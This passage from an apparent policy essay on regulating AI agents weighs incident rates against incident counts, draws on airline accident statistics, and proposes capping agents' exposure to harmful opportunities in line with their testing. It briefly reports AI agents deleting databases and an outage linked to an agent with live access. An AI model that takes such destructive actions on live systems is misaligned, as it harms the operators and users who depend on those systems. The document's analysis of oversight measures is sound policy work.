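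The code's review requirements go further than those in the two company policies. It lists access to additional tools and material changes in how people use a model among the reasons to update the report on that model, and it treats the number of users as a source of risk. It generally expects companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In the central scenario, opportunities would grow 3.4-fold in that time. A numerical trigger, such as a new review whenever opportunities double, would apply about every three and a half months at that pace and about once every two decades at the airlines' growth rate.

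### Arguments for a rate and for a count

A rate per action or per opportunity lets a regulator compare a developer with a thousand customers to one with a million. It also measures something the developer can change. A developer can train its model to refuse a destructive command, but it doesn't decide how many customers give the model a working password.

Limiting the number of incidents per company can penalise a safer developer for winning more customers and push work towards worse agents. Suppose customers' tasks give agents 10 million opportunities a year to do serious harm. One developer's agents do harm once in a million opportunities, and a rival's once in 100,000. If the safer developer serves everyone, ten incidents are expected. If a limit of five incidents a year forces it to turn away half the work and the rival takes that half, the expected total rises to 55.

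The main argument for a count is that the harm people suffer depends on how many incidents happen. The number of deleted databases can rise even if the rate falls every year. This matters most where many small exposures add up. A company that expects 0.26 incidents a year may reasonably think its agents are safe enough, but if a thousand similar companies use the same model, the model's developer should expect 260 a year. If the total grows because new customers join, no single customer will notice any change.

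Rates are also easier to manipulate. A developer that reported harm per tool call could halve its rate, without reducing harm, by having agents split each task into twice as many calls. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2016) measures accident rates per departure because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, passenger miles or the number of aircraft. Final approach and landing take up about 4% of a 90-minute flight, but 49% of the fatal accidents from 2006 to 2015 happened in those phases. An extra hour of cruising adds little risk, and the same is true of a hundred file reads by an agent. Irreversible actions on live systems are probably the closest equivalent to departures, although nobody has yet shown that incidents correlate with them as strongly.

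Anyone counting accidents or incidents must decide which ones to include. Boeing lists 83 deaths in commercial jet accidents in 2025. It leaves out the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, because the official category for that crash was still "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing published. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, includes the crash and counts 387 deaths on a somewhat different set of flights, as Flight Safety Foundation reports. Agent incidents are much harder to classify than crashes. Amazon, for instance, attributed the outage linked to its Kiro agent to misconfigured access, and a company trying to keep its count of agent incidents below a target would have a strong incentive to classify incidents the same way.

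The same ICAO figures show that even a count of incidents can fail to reflect the total harm. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of fatal accidents worldwide fell, and the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Ahmedabad crash accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths. The Hugging Face attack showed that counts of agent incidents can have the same problem.

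An authority can derive a target rate from a target count. It would decide how many incidents a year are tolerable, divide by the forecast number of opportunities, and give developers the result as the maximum propensity for their agents. The airline target worked roughly this way, and its fivefold cut in the rate left plenty of room for 1.6-fold growth in exposure. A fixed rate is much less safe for agents, because their exposure might grow more than fivefold in well under a year. The authority would need to recompute the rate from measured exposure, so operators would have to report their agents' opportunities to do serious harm, as airlines report departures. Without departure reports, Marshall could not give an accident rate for Eastern-built jets.

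### Capping exposure instead

The commission took traffic growth for granted, since an airline can't carry more people without flying more. But an operator can often give AI agents more work without giving them more chances to do serious harm. An agent that writes twice as many reports from a copy of the database creates no new opportunities. The company in the forecast could meet its target with its current agents if it held opportunities at 2,160 a month, for example by removing live credentials from most runs.

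The cap can follow from the evidence. If an agent has gone through n trials without harm, its propensity is probably below 3/n, so

largest exposure = tolerated number of incidents × n / 3.

With 300,000 failure-free trials and a tolerance of one incident a year, the company could allow 100,000 opportunities a year, and it could raise that limit only in proportion to its testing. In the central scenario, with steady percentage growth, it would reach the limit at the end of the eleventh month. It would then have to stop granting access or run another 78,000 failure-free trials to cover all 126,000 of the year's opportunities.

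Unlike a lower propensity, a cap holds back useful work along with the harm, and a strict one may lead employees to run agents outside the company's systems, where nobody counts the agents' actions. A cap also works less well for a developer than for an operator, because a developer sees its customers' requests but often can't tell which of them reach a live system. But an operator can apply a cap immediately, while a model twelve times safer may not arrive within the year.
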